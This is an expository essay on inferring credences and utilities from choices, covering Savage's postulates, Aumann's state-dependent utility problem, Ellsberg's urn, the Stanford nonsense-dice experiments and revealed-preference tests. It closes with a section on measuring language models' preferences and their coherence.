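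De Finetti had assumed that one can divide the world into any number of equally likely events. Savage thought critics could fairly call this ad hoc, and preferred P6 because it doesn't mention equal likelihood. Suppose Dora has a credence of 0.30 in rain and 0.31 in a late train. P6 requires some division of the world into events so improbable that adding any one of them to rain leaves it less likely than the late train. The possible sequences from ten tosses of a coin that she believes lands heads 60% of the time form such a division. The most likely sequence, ten heads, has a probability of about 0.006, which is less than the 0.01 difference between her two credences.

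P6 is easier to accept than de Finetti's assumption, but it isn't weaker. Savage showed that, together with his other postulates, it implies that equally likely divisions of every size exist, and somewhat more. It also requires infinitely many states. If the only uncertainties were the weather and three tosses of the coin, Dora might satisfy every other postulate and still have no exact credence in rain that her choices could reveal.

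### Utility comes last

Once the experimenter has the probabilities, he can use them to measure utilities. Savage proved from P1 to P6 that the subject cares only about the probability of each prize, not about which events produce it. Suppose the experimenter knows that Clara is indifferent between 10 dollars for sure and a bet that pays 100 dollars on two of the eight coin sequences and nothing on the other six. He can set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of 100 dollars at 1, and conclude that 10 dollars has a utility of 0.25. Ramsey's experimenter got the same figure by halving the scale twice.

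Savage took this part of the theory almost unchanged from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who had shown in the 1940s how to measure utility when the probabilities are given. He added a way to derive the probabilities from preferences too.

### What the ranking leaves open

The argument about W and L assumed that each prize has the same utility in every state. P3 and P4 exclude some violations of this assumption, but not all. The economist Robert Aumann raised this problem in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze published in 1987 as an appendix to a chapter of his own. Baccelli develops several versions of Aumann's case.

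Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. He is a surgeon, so she wants to know how likely he thinks the operation is to succeed. His credence in success is 0.5, but her adviser, a decision theorist, tries to work out his credence from his bets.

In one version, Mr Smith would become more cautious if his wife died. His utility for money is linear if she lives, but the square root of the sum if she dies. The adviser offers him a prize that depends either on the operation failing, or on it succeeding and a spinner with five equal sectors stopping on red. His credence in failure is 0.5, and his credence in both success and red is 0.1.

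| Prize | Expected utility if it depends on success and red | Expected utility if it depends on failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| 9 dollars | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

He bets on success and red when the prize is 100 dollars, but on failure when it is 9 dollars. This violates P4, so the adviser can at least see that something is wrong. In another version, grief would make him an ascetic who prefers less money to more, which violates P3.

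Baccelli points out that neither husband is irrational. P3 and P4 are conditions for this way of measuring credence to work, and a person can violate them without making a mistake.

Suppose instead that Mr Smith would enjoy everything half as much without his wife. A bet of 100 dollars on success has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50, and the same bet on failure has 0.5 × 50 = 25. The adviser compares these with bets on sequences of coin tosses. A bet of 100 dollars on a set of sequences with probability q has an expected utility of q × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50) = 75q, so Mr Smith finds the bet on success exactly as good as a bet on two thirds of the sequences. The adviser therefore records his credence in success as 2/3, although it is really 0.5.

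This husband satisfies all seven postulates. Choices can violate P4 if the state changes the value of 9 dollars relative to 100, but not if it scales the value of every prize by the same factor. As with Anna and Ben, other credences fit his choices equally well if the utilities are rescaled to match. Savage's theorem picks out the only probability that fits the choices when combined with a utility that is the same in every state, but it gives no reason to think the subject's utility is the same in every state.

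In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler also work within Savage's framework but let utility vary with the event. Their axioms lead to an expected-utility representation in which the probabilities are not unique. They then give an economic reason for selecting one as the subjective probability.

In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used two currencies to show how arbitrary the choice can be. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 150 yen tomorrow. An investor is indifferent between winning a dollar if the rate is 100 and winning a dollar if it is 150. If a dollar is worth the same to her at both rates, her credence in each is 0.5. But the same prizes are 100 yen at the lower rate and 150 yen at the higher one. If a *yen* is worth the same to her at both rates, her credence in the lower rate is 0.6,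 since 0.6 × 100 = 0.4 × 150. Her bets fit both assumptions, so an experimenter who wants a single number has to decide which currency keeps its value.

### Savage's reply, and his own doubts

Savage answered Aumann as he had answered the objection about the picnic. According to Baccelli, he held that the consequences are combinations such as "50 dollars and the operation has failed" or "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded", rather than sums of money. Mr Smith may value the first less than the second. Because they are different prizes, his utility for each can stay the same in every state.

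Baccelli objects that the new description produces acts that nobody could carry out, such as one that gives Mr Smith 50 dollars and a successful operation even if the operation fails. Baccelli also objects that, under this description, nobody's utility can depend on the state, so a person can no longer violate P3 or P4.

I think the first objection is the more serious one for measurement.

Ranking events requires offering the same prize first on one event and then on another. But "50 dollars and the operation has failed" can't be offered as the prize for the operation's success. Ramsey had the same problem with complete worlds.

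Savage had already found a version of the problem. In his book, a man called Jones is deciding whether to buy a convertible. The car's value depends on things Jones doesn't yet know, such as whether he will get a long vacation somewhere warm, even though the car looks like a definite prize. Savage thought nearly everything we treat as a prize is uncertain in this way. In his terms, we make decisions in a "small world" that leaves out most of what matters, and what counts as a prize in that world is an act in a larger one.

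Suppose Jones has a credence of 0.5 that he will get the vacation. Having the convertible is worth 3 units to him if he does and 1 unit if he doesn't. An experimenter who uses the convertible as the prize will measure his credence in the vacation as

(0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75.

If the only prizes are the convertible and nothing, and there are enough coin tosses to satisfy P6, Jones violates none of the postulates. If the experimenter also used a cash prize that Jones valued equally with and without the vacation, Jones would treat the two events as equally likely when betting for cash but not when betting for the car. That would violate P4 and reveal the problem.

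Savage called a small world that satisfies the postulates but may give the wrong probability a "pseudo-microcosm". He proved that the utilities are still correct, which he found somewhat surprising. He felt the danger of being misled was remote, but he couldn't find a practical test for it and considered this "ground for caution". He gave a lottery as an example of a safe case because the numbers drawn are "utterly irrelevant" to an ordinary person's life except through the prizes. This is very close to saying they are ethically neutral. Their irrelevance is a good reason to trust the method for lottery draws, but not for operations or vacations.

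### Ellsberg's urn

Some people's choices don't fit any probability, even with state-independent utility. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) presents the standard example, which Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The subject chooses between bets on one ball drawn from the urn, with a prize of, say, 100 dollars.

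| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| On black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| On red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| On black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Many people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow. Suppose one of them has credence 1/3 in red and credence b in black. Her first preference implies that b is less than 1/3. Her second implies that 2/3 is more than 1 − b, so b is more than 1/3, which contradicts the first result.

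These preferences violate P2. The bets on red and on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow, and the two-colour bets both pay 100 dollars if it is yellow. If the yellow outcome is ignored, the choice between the two-colour bets is the same as the choice between red and black.

One reading is that the subject has made a mistake. Savage had reached this conclusion about his own answers to a similar puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais, in which all the probabilities are known. Allais offered two choices:

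- 500,000 dollars for sure, or a gamble with a 10% chance of 2.5 million, an 89% chance of 500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing;
- an 11% chance of 500,000 dollars, or a 10% chance of 2.5 million.

Savage at first preferred the sure 500,000 dollars in the top choice and the chance of 2.5 million in the bottom one. He then imagined a lottery with 100 tickets. On 89 of them, it makes no difference which option he picks. On the other 11, he faces the same options in both choices, either 500,000 dollars on every ticket or 2.5 million on ten tickets and nothing on the eleventh. He found that he preferred the 500,000, so he changed his answer to the bottom choice, concluding that he had corrected an error. He compared himself to a man who adds a radio costing 93.85 dollars to a car costing 2,134.56 because the difference seems trifling, then realises he would never pay that much for a radio if he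 already had the car.

The same reasoning applies to the urn. If the ball is yellow, the subject's choice doesn't matter, so she should decide as if it were red or black, and decide the same way both times.

The other reading is that she is being reasonably cautious. She knows that the chance of red is 1/3 and the chance of black or yellow is 2/3, but the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Formenti considers her preferences defensible, at least when the stakes are high enough. They also follow from a simple rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989, which is to judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over all the probabilities one takes seriously. The worst case is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, while it is 2/3 for black or yellow and 1/3 for red or yellow. She could assume that the urn holds 30 black balls and 30 yellow ones, but nothing she knows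 about it supports that assumption over many others.

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, gives another reason not to simply call her mistaken. He regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument that compares a decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and he thinks the comparison is more convincing in some cases than in others. The comparison is exact for the red balls, but she would have to make up the odds for the black ones.

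Savage accepted that anyone who still had such preferences after thorough deliberation would have to abandon or modify the sure-thing principle. Formenti reports that experiments have found Ellsberg's pattern in a wide range of settings. This shows that the pattern is common, but Savage's test is whether people still show it after seeing the argument about the yellow column.

The practical result for an experimenter is the same on either reading. He will conclude that her credence in black is below 1/3 if he compares only the single-colour bets, and above 1/3 if he compares only the two-colour bets. He needs both comparisons to discover that she has no single credence in black.

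### What Savage and Ramsey each require

Ellsberg's urn is a problem for Ramsey too. Suppose the subject follows the worst-case rule and her utility is linear in money. She values "100 dollars if black, otherwise nothing" at zero, so Ramsey's formula gives her a credence of 0 in black. She values "nothing if black, otherwise 100 dollars" at 33.33 dollars, so the formula now gives her a credence of (1/3 − 1)/(0 − 1), or 2/3. Ramsey assumed that the credence would be the same whichever prizes the experimenter used.

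Ramsey needs very few chance events, but he requires a prize halfway in value between any two others. Savage can measure credences with only two prizes, but he requires events of every probability. Savage's requirement is easier to approximate in practice, since anyone can toss a coin a few more times, while cash prizes can't be divided more finely than a cent.

Taken literally, Ramsey's axioms and Savage's cannot both hold for the same set of prizes. Ramsey's fifth axiom implies that there is always a prize as far above 100 dollars in value as 100 dollars is above nothing, then another the same distance above that, and so on without end. Savage added a note to the 1972 edition saying that he and the mathematician Peter Fishburn had discovered, to his surprise, that his postulates imply an upper and a lower limit to utility.

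The most important difference for identifying credences is what Ramsey and Savage each assume about events. Ramsey's exchange test works if the gap in value between two prizes is the same whether the coin lands heads or tails. Savage needs the gap to be the same in *every* state, including those in which Mr Smith's wife has died. He avoids the search for a neutral proposition by assuming that every event is neutral in this respect.

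Because Ramsey assumes less, his experimenter can correct the adviser's mistake about Mr Smith. He offers a choice between two gambles on a coin:

- if it lands heads, Mrs Smith survives and her husband gets 100 dollars, and if it lands tails, she dies and he gets nothing;
- if it lands heads, she survives and he gets nothing, and if it lands tails, she dies and he gets 100 dollars.

Mrs Smith's chances are the same in both gambles, so only the money can affect Mr Smith's preference. He prefers the top gamble, but becomes indifferent when the experimenter lowers its prize to 50 dollars. A dollar is therefore worth half as much to him if his wife dies as if she lives. His bets on the operation implied odds of 2 to 1 in favour of success. Halving those odds gives even odds, which match his credence of 0.5.

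Baccelli doubts that Ramsey's approach solves the problem. He argues that if no prize can occur in two different states, the approach can't express the problem, and if some prizes can, it has the same gap as Savage's. But he recommends a similar remedy, from another theorem of Karni and Schmeidler's. The subject compares lotteries with stated probabilities over combinations such as "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded". Because the probabilities are stated, his own credences don't affect the comparison, and the experimenter can learn how the value of money depends on the outcome. Baccelli admits that nobody could actually make the choices these preferences describe. For example, Mr Smith would have to imagine a coin that decides whether his wife lives, although he can bet real money on her operation.

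## What a finite set of choices can verify

Savage's subject ranks every conceivable act, and Ramsey's ranks whole futures. A real experimenter has a record of perhaps a hundred choices. That record can contradict some of the assumptions behind the three methods, but not the assumption that there are more prizes or events than the experimenter has offered. A few assumptions make no difference to the subject's bets, so the record would be the same if they were false.

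| | A pattern of choices can refute it | No finite record can refute it by itself | Bets on the event can't test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Finetti | Nobody can make a Dutch book against the subject's prices | The subject has a price for every event, at stakes as small as the experimenter likes | A dollar is worth the same whether or not the event happens |
| Ramsey | Two differences in value that equal a third also equal each other | Some prize is exactly halfway in value between any two others | The coin is ethically neutral |
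| Savage | The sure-thing principle | The world divides into ever less likely events | Every prize has the same utility in every state |

### Patterns that refute an axiom

Someone who chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A may have circular preferences, or she may be indifferent between all three. The experimenter can rule out indifference by adding a cent to each option she turned down and offering the choices again. If she prefers more money to less and still makes the same three choices, no ranking fits her choices.

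Circular preferences do occur in practice. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes an experiment in which Davidson and Suppes offered seven music students gambles with classical records as prizes. So many choices were intransitive that it was hard even to rank the records, probably because most of the students found them too similar.

Two choices are enough to refute the sure-thing principle, as with the bets on Ellsberg's urn, provided the subject isn't indifferent and doesn't change her preferences between them. The theory doesn't imply that preferences stay the same from one minute to the next, so every test of it also has to assume that they do.

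### Axioms about what exists

Suppose the experimenter is looking for the sum that Clara values exactly halfway between nothing and 30 dollars. She finds 9.99 dollars too little and 10 dollars too much. This doesn't refute Ramsey's axiom that a midpoint exists, because 9.99 dollars plus a slightly better cup of coffee might be the midpoint. The experimenter could reject the axiom if he knew that no other prizes existed, but he can't learn that from her choices. Andrews makes the same point about continuity axioms, which have no content for a finite collection of options.

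These axioms still matter, because the other axioms imply less without them. Suppes mentions a proof by the mathematicians Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg that comparisons between events can satisfy de Finetti's early axioms even when no probability fits the comparisons. Suppose five horses run a race, and Dora chooses which horses a 100-dollar prize depends on.

| Dora prefers the prize to depend on | rather than on |
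|---|---|
| Ash | Birch or Cedar |
| Cedar or Dogwood | Ash or Birch |
| Birch or Elm | Ash or Cedar |
| Ash, Birch or Cedar | Dogwood or Elm |

No two of these preferences conflict. They even extend to a ranking of all 32 sets of horses that has no cycles and in which adding a horse to two sets that both lack it never changes their order. But Ash, Birch and Cedar each appear twice in each column, and Dogwood and Elm each appear once in each. If Dora had credences, the two columns would therefore have the same total. Her preferences require the left total to be larger, so no credences fit.

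Savage's theorem excludes this ranking because P6 adds many other events, such as sequences of coin tosses, that Dora would have to compare with the horses. If she ranked them all, she would violate another postulate. The four choices therefore refute Savage's postulates taken together, but they don't show which one fails, and it could be P6. An experimenter with a finite record needs to test the whole record at once, because checking the axioms one at a time could miss a pattern like Dora's.

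### What the bets leave open

State-independent utility is partly testable, since some of Mr Smith's possible reactions to his wife's death would violate Savage's P3 or P4. But if an event changes the value of every prize by the same factor, no bet on it will reveal this. Treating the utility scale as the same in every state is then a convention for choosing one probability out of the many that fit his choices.

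Ramsey's experimenter could check whether the convention gives the right answer for a particular person by asking her to choose between whole futures, but no bookmaker can offer that choice.

### Dice marked with nonsense

Ramsey's first axiom is also an existence claim, but a finite search can verify this one. An experimenter who finds an ethically neutral proposition no longer has to assume the axiom, though failing to find one doesn't refute it.

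In 1954, the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel looked for an ethically neutral proposition at Stanford. *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955) describes the search, and a book followed in 1957. They wanted to improve on a Harvard experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, who had told their subjects the odds of each gamble and assumed that the subjects' credences matched. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes objected that it was just as plausible to assume that utility was linear in money and calculate credences from the same choices.

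In pilot studies they tried a coin, then odd and even numbers on a die, then two coins that either matched or didn't. Each time, most subjects preferred to bet on one outcome over the other. Moscati says that subjects often preferred to win on heads, and takes this to show that they thought heads more probable. They might instead have enjoyed winning on heads more, which would have led to the same choices.

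The solution was a die with the syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. Earlier research had found that people associated almost nothing with such syllables. Two more dice had other pairs of syllables.

The subjects were nineteen male students who had come to do stapling for a dollar an hour but were given two dollars in chips to gamble with. The experimenters warned them that they might lose all the chips and have to staple for nothing, but had privately promised the employment service that nobody would average less than two dollars a session.

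To test the die, the experimenters offered pairs of nearly symmetrical bets. In one pair, the student could win 5 cents on ZOJ and lose 5 on ZEJ, or win 6 cents on ZEJ and lose 5 on ZOJ. In another, he could win 13 cents on ZOJ and lose 2 on ZEJ, or win 13 cents on ZEJ and lose 3 on ZOJ. He passed if he always took the bet that was a cent better. If utility is linear over these few cents, a student who took the better bet in both pairs had a credence in ZOJ between 0.484 and 0.524.

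All nineteen students passed with all three dice. A student like Ben, whose credences and values happened to cancel out, would have passed too, but it would be a strange coincidence for this to happen with three pairs of meaningless syllables.

Luck could still change the students' answers. A student who won several times in a row became more confident, and after three straight ZOJs, most students temporarily thought another ZOJ less likely. The experimenters therefore switched dice after every throw. When they later measured utilities, they let each student roll only after he had made all his choices.

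### Six sums of money

Davidson and colleagues set the utility of losing 4 cents at −1 and of winning 6 cents at 1. They then looked for a loss that would make a student indifferent between losing 4 cents for sure and a throw of the die that would either win him 6 cents or cost him that loss. If the larger loss has utility x, then

½ × 1 + ½ × x = −1,

so x is −3. Someone with linear utility would accept a loss of 14 cents here. One student switched between 10 and 11 cents. In the same way, the experimenters found sums with utilities of 3, −5 and 5. They could locate each only within a range, since they worked in whole cents.

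Almost any answers up to this point would have produced a scale, so the experimenters tested whether the scale predicted further choices. For example, "win 6 cents, or lose the sum with utility −5" should be as good as "lose 4 cents, or lose the sum with utility −3", because the utilities add up to −4 in both cases. The experimenters used this pair of gambles to measure the sum with utility −3 again and checked that the new range contained the old one. They made three more checks of this kind, and fifteen of the nineteen students passed them all.

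That result is slightly weakened because, for about a third of the students, the experimenters adjusted the original sum by a cent, in one case twice, and tried again. They reasoned that a student who liked gambling would have answered the question about a sure loss differently. This is plausible, but the adjusted check is no longer independent evidence for these students.

Moscati reports that ten of the fifteen students tended to seek risk with winnings and avoid it with losses, and two did the reverse. Only the other three had utility curves that were roughly linear in money. When the experimenters retested eight of the students days or weeks later, seven gave substantially the same answers.

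Davidson and colleagues proved that a utility scale needs only six sums of money instead of Ramsey's infinitely many midpoints. The sums must be equally spaced in value, and the student's choices must satisfy a few simple axioms. They describe the axiom that requires equal spacing as a restriction on the set of prizes rather than a requirement of rationality. They satisfied it by searching for suitable sums, which works for money because it comes in small steps but would be difficult for most other prizes. They also had to guess the shape of the utility curve between the six points.

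With seven of the students, they went on to measure a credence. They used a die that could land on only four sides, each with its own syllable. In one question, a student chose between these gambles:

- win the sum with utility 3 if a certain side came up, and otherwise receive a sum that the experimenters varied;
- lose the sum with utility −3 if that side came up, and otherwise win 6 cents.

Suppose the student is indifferent when the varied sum is a loss of 4 cents. If c is his credence in that side, then

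3c − (1 − c) = −3c + (1 − c),

and c is 1/4. The experimenters repeated the measurement with two other sets of prizes, since Ramsey had simply assumed that all prizes would give the same credence. For five of the seven students, the three ranges overlapped. One student's credence was between 0.19 and 0.21, and for four of the five it was below 0.25. For another student, the three ranges were 0.41 to 1.00, 0.28 to 0.67 and 0.16 to 0.35, which have no value in common.

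### Testing purchases at given prices

Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, found a test that doesn't require the experimenter to search for special prizes or neutral events. It uses purchases of claims, which are tickets that pay one dollar if a particular state occurs. The agent has a budget, sees a price for each claim and decides how many of each to buy. The test shows whether any credences, combined with any concave utility curve for money, could explain every purchase. (A curve is concave if an extra dollar is never worth more to someone with more money.)

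Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, explains that if a risk-averse agent chooses to have more money in one state than in another, she must either think that state more likely or face a lower price for claims on it.

Two states and two purchases are enough for a violation. Suppose Fay buys claims on rain and on dry weather in each of two weeks. Her information about the weather, including the forecast, is the same both times, but the prices and her budget differ.

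| | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 60 cents | 40 cents | 120 | 70 | 100 dollars |
| Week 2 | 40 cents | 60 cents | 35 | 60 | 50 dollars |

Let r be her credence in rain, and let m(x) be the utility of one more dollar when she already has x dollars from her claims. If she is buying the best combination, the last cent she spends on each kind of claim must bring her the same expected utility. For week 1, this means that

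r × m(120) / 0.60 = (1 − r) × m(70) / 0.40.

Rearranging gives

r / (1 − r) = 1.5 × m(70) / m(120).

An extra dollar is worth at least as much to her at 70 dollars as at 120, so the right side is at least 1.5. Her credence in rain is therefore at least 0.6. The same calculation for week 2 gives

r / (1 − r) = (2/3) × m(60) / m(35),

which is at most 2/3, so her credence in rain is at most 0.4. No single credence fits both weeks, whatever the shape of her concave utility curve.

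Echenique and Saito express this as a condition on prices alone. The experimenter pairs each larger purchase with a smaller one and divides the price of the larger by the price of the smaller. Fay bought more rain claims at 0.60 than dry claims at 0.40 in week 1, and more dry claims at 0.60 than rain claims at 0.40 in week 2. The product of the two ratios is 2.25, but it can't exceed 1 for an agent with a single credence.

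The experimenter must pair purchases so that each state appears as often among the larger purchases as among the smaller ones, and so does each week. The unknown credences and the value of a dollar of budget then cancel out when he multiplies the equations together, leaving only prices and slopes of the utility curve. With more states and more weeks, he can link purchases in longer chains, and every chain has to satisfy the condition. Echenique and Saito proved that if every chain satisfies it, some credences and some concave utility curve explain all the purchases. A computer can efficiently check the condition for every chain without listing them.

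The example of Dora's horses needed this kind of test. It covers everything that expected utility with a concave utility curve implies for the recorded purchases, and it doesn't require further prizes or events to exist.

### What passing and failing leave open

Fay may still have a steady credence in rain. Echenique and Saito show that a weaker version of their condition allows the utility curve to differ from state to state, and Fay satisfies it. For example, both purchases fit the belief that rain is as likely as not if an extra dollar has the following values to her. On a wet day, it is worth 4 units when she has 35 dollars and 3 when she has 120. On a dry day, it is worth 6 units when she has 60 dollars and 2 when she has 70.

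A different purchase in week 2 would rule out this explanation too. Suppose Fay had 100 dollars again and bought 70 rain claims and 120 dry ones. In each week, she could have bought the other week's claims and had 10 dollars left over. If she always prefers more money to less, no fixed preferences over combinations of claims can explain both purchases, whether or not those preferences are based on credences.

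Passing the test also leaves many credences possible. Suppose the experimenter knows only Fay's week 1 purchase, which shows that her credence in rain is at least 0.6. He then offers rain claims at 70 cents and dry claims at 30, and she spends 100 dollars on 85 rain claims and 135 dry ones. This shows that her credence in rain is at most 0.7. For every credence from 0.6 to 0.7, some concave utility curve fits both purchases. Purchases at more prices could narrow this range, but only if we assume that her utility for money is the same in both states. Without that assumption, purchases could not distinguish Anna from Ben, who would buy the same claims at every price.

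The restriction to concave utility can mislead too. Suppose a gambler's utility is the square of the money he receives, and his credence in rain is 0.8. He always does best by spending his whole budget on one kind of claim. With a budget of B dollars, rain claims at price p and dry claims at price q, he chooses rain when

0.8 × (B/p)² > 0.2 × (B/q)²,

which is true whenever a rain claim costs less than twice as much as a dry one. Someone with linear utility and a credence of 2/3 would buy exactly the same claims. The gambler passes the test, and as the experimenter tries more prices, the credences that fit will close in on 2/3 instead of 0.8. Other researchers have developed tests that allow any shape of curve, but Echenique and Saito point out that these can lead to equations that no known method solves efficiently.

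The test also applies only to a single good, such as money, and does not allow for small mistakes. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) relaxes it by letting credences, prices or utilities vary a little from one purchase to the next. One concave curve could explain both of Fay's purchases only if her odds on rain fell by a factor of at least 2.25 between the two weeks, which is too much to put down to carelessness.

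### A proposal for language models

Andrews proposes using this test on language models. An experimenter would describe some possible states, give the model a budget and a price for each claim, ask it to divide the money, and then repeat the question with other prices. The experimenter wouldn't need to know the right answers or find out which state occurred, and a model can answer far more questions than a student can in two hours.

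The paper also turns the test into a score between 0 and 1. To compute it, one multiplies the larger purchase in every comparison by the same factor, lowering the factor from 1 until the comparisons in which that purchase is still larger are consistent. The factor at that point is the score, so an agent who passes the test scores 1. Fay bought 120 claims against 70 in week 1 and 60 against 35 in week 2. Both comparisons drop out at a factor of about 0.58, which is her score. Developers could use the score in training as well as in evaluation.

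Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each set of questions, since there is no obvious reason for its answers as a farmer to agree with its answers as an investor. But if the model answers differently when the experimenter merely rewords a question, the inconsistencies should count against it.

In August 2026, Andrews wrote that tests of this kind on language models' choices "appear not to exist". If someone runs one, a high score will not necessarily reveal the model's credences. A model that always bought equal numbers of every claim would receive the same amount whatever happened. It would pass at any prices, and its purchases would be consistent with every possible credence. A cautious model might well do this, as might one that took the prices to be the market's probabilities.

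### What a failure shows

If an agent's choices don't fit expected utility, one could conclude that the agent has no credences, or only that Ramsey's method can't measure them. Ramsey's own words support both readings. He wrote that we "define degree of belief in a way which presupposes" expected utility, which implies that such an agent has no degrees of belief. But he also compared his method to measurement in physics, which he thought always involved "a certain amount of hypothesis or fiction". Physicists still take rods to have lengths, even though two rods may each look the same length as a third and yet look different from each other.

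The Stanford results support the measurement view. Four of the nineteen students had no consistent utility scale. Two disliked gambling with their pay, and the other two were very tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically. Yet all four had passed the test with the nonsense dice, consistently treating ZOJ and ZEJ as equally likely. If credences were only numbers in a successful expected-utility description of someone's choices, these four students would have had no credences.

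Suppes agrees with Ramsey that beliefs help to cause actions, but finds it unsatisfactory to know them only by their effects. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had a similar complaint about electricity. He could measure currents, but he didn't think he had a complete theory until he knew what a current was and how it moved. Suppes also complains that Ramsey was too casual about how to tell a belief from something a person merely imagines.

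Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, who came up with the Zen monk, went further in a 2007 paper, arguing that credences can't be defined in terms of betting behaviour or preferences, and that bets don't work as a measure of them either. They concluded that degree of belief is a primitive concept, which we can understand through its place in our best theory of rational belief and decision without defining it in other terms.

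This fits the monk, but it also lets us say that someone has a credence whatever she chooses, so the claim needs other evidence. We have such evidence for the Mr Smith who would become more cautious as a widower. He violates P4, but he is a surgeon and can explain both his opinion of the operation and why his wife's death would change his attitude to money. The person who bets on Ellsberg's urn can also explain her choices, but only by saying that she has no idea how many of the balls are black.

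## Whether a language model has stable preferences over prizes

De Finetti, Ramsey and Savage inferred credences from choices between prizes, so their methods need a subject who ranks the prizes the same way from one question to the next. The Stanford students had a reason to choose carefully, because they were gambling with their pay. When the subject is a language model, the experimenter usually just describes a prize in the prompt, the model replies with a letter or a number, and nobody pays anything.

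### Prizes that exist only as descriptions

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The list ranged from "You receive $10" and "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid striking the Earth. For each pair, they asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

A model that always picks 100 dollars over 10 may have a habit of naming the larger sum, or it may be predicting what a person would take. It may also want the money, in the sense that it would work harder or give something up to get it. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the written reasoning of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, as it chose between 20 and 30 dollars. The model wrote that an AI can't receive money and that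 the question might be testing whether it knew this. It concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the 30 dollars.

A habit of choosing one prize over another might be enough for measuring credence. To find out which of two events a subject thinks is more probable, Savage's experimenter only needs the subject to treat one prize as better whichever event it depends on, even if that prize gives the subject no pleasure. But the habit must work for gambles as well as for sure prizes, and a habit of naming the larger number might not. A model with that habit could choose "100 dollars if it rains" over "90 dollars if it doesn't" however unlikely it thought rain was.

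The prompt can also change a model's choices by giving it a role. Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a particular American politician and measured its utilities again. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as a frightened person, and it almost stopped gambling, even when the gamble was worth more on average than the sure sum. The frightened character might give less weight to the stated chance of winning or place less value on the prize, and its refusals fit both explanations. A role can therefore change credences and utilities together, so an experimenter has to use the same role when measuring both.

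Nor does a model always give the same answer twice. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software usually draws one at random. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked most questions ten times, put the options in both orders, and recorded how often each one won. They then fitted a description in which an outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with a variance σ². Outcome x beats outcome y with probability

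Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, x wins about 84% of the time.

On this scale, the distance between two prizes depends on how reliably the model picks one over the other. Ramsey derived his distances from gambles, and the two measures can differ. Clara would choose 101 dollars over 100 every time, which puts them far apart on the first scale but very close together on Ramsey's. Mazeika and colleagues checked this by including lotteries, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, among the outcomes to be ranked. They found that a lottery's fitted utility was closer to the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their chances, in more capable models. They found the same trend for events without stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democratic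 victory in the 2028 presidential election was roughly the expected utility of the individual candidates who might win it.

### Cycles, ladders and extra options

If a model chose at random between each pair of three outcomes, its choices would form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and found cycles less than 1% of the time in the largest ones. They also fitted utilities to some of each model's choices and used them to predict the rest, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models.

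Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, dispute the claim that coherence comes with scale. They took 100 outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from the least to the most desirable. They then compared every version with the same 30 statements, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are coherent, a better version should win against a given statement at least as often as a worse one. Each test checks this for all seven versions of one outcome against one statement, which gives 3,000 tests per model. On average, the models passed 59.5%.

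| Model | Passed when answering directly | Passed when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The full-sized GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini whether or not it reasoned first. Reasoning helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time, so they could identify which versions were better.

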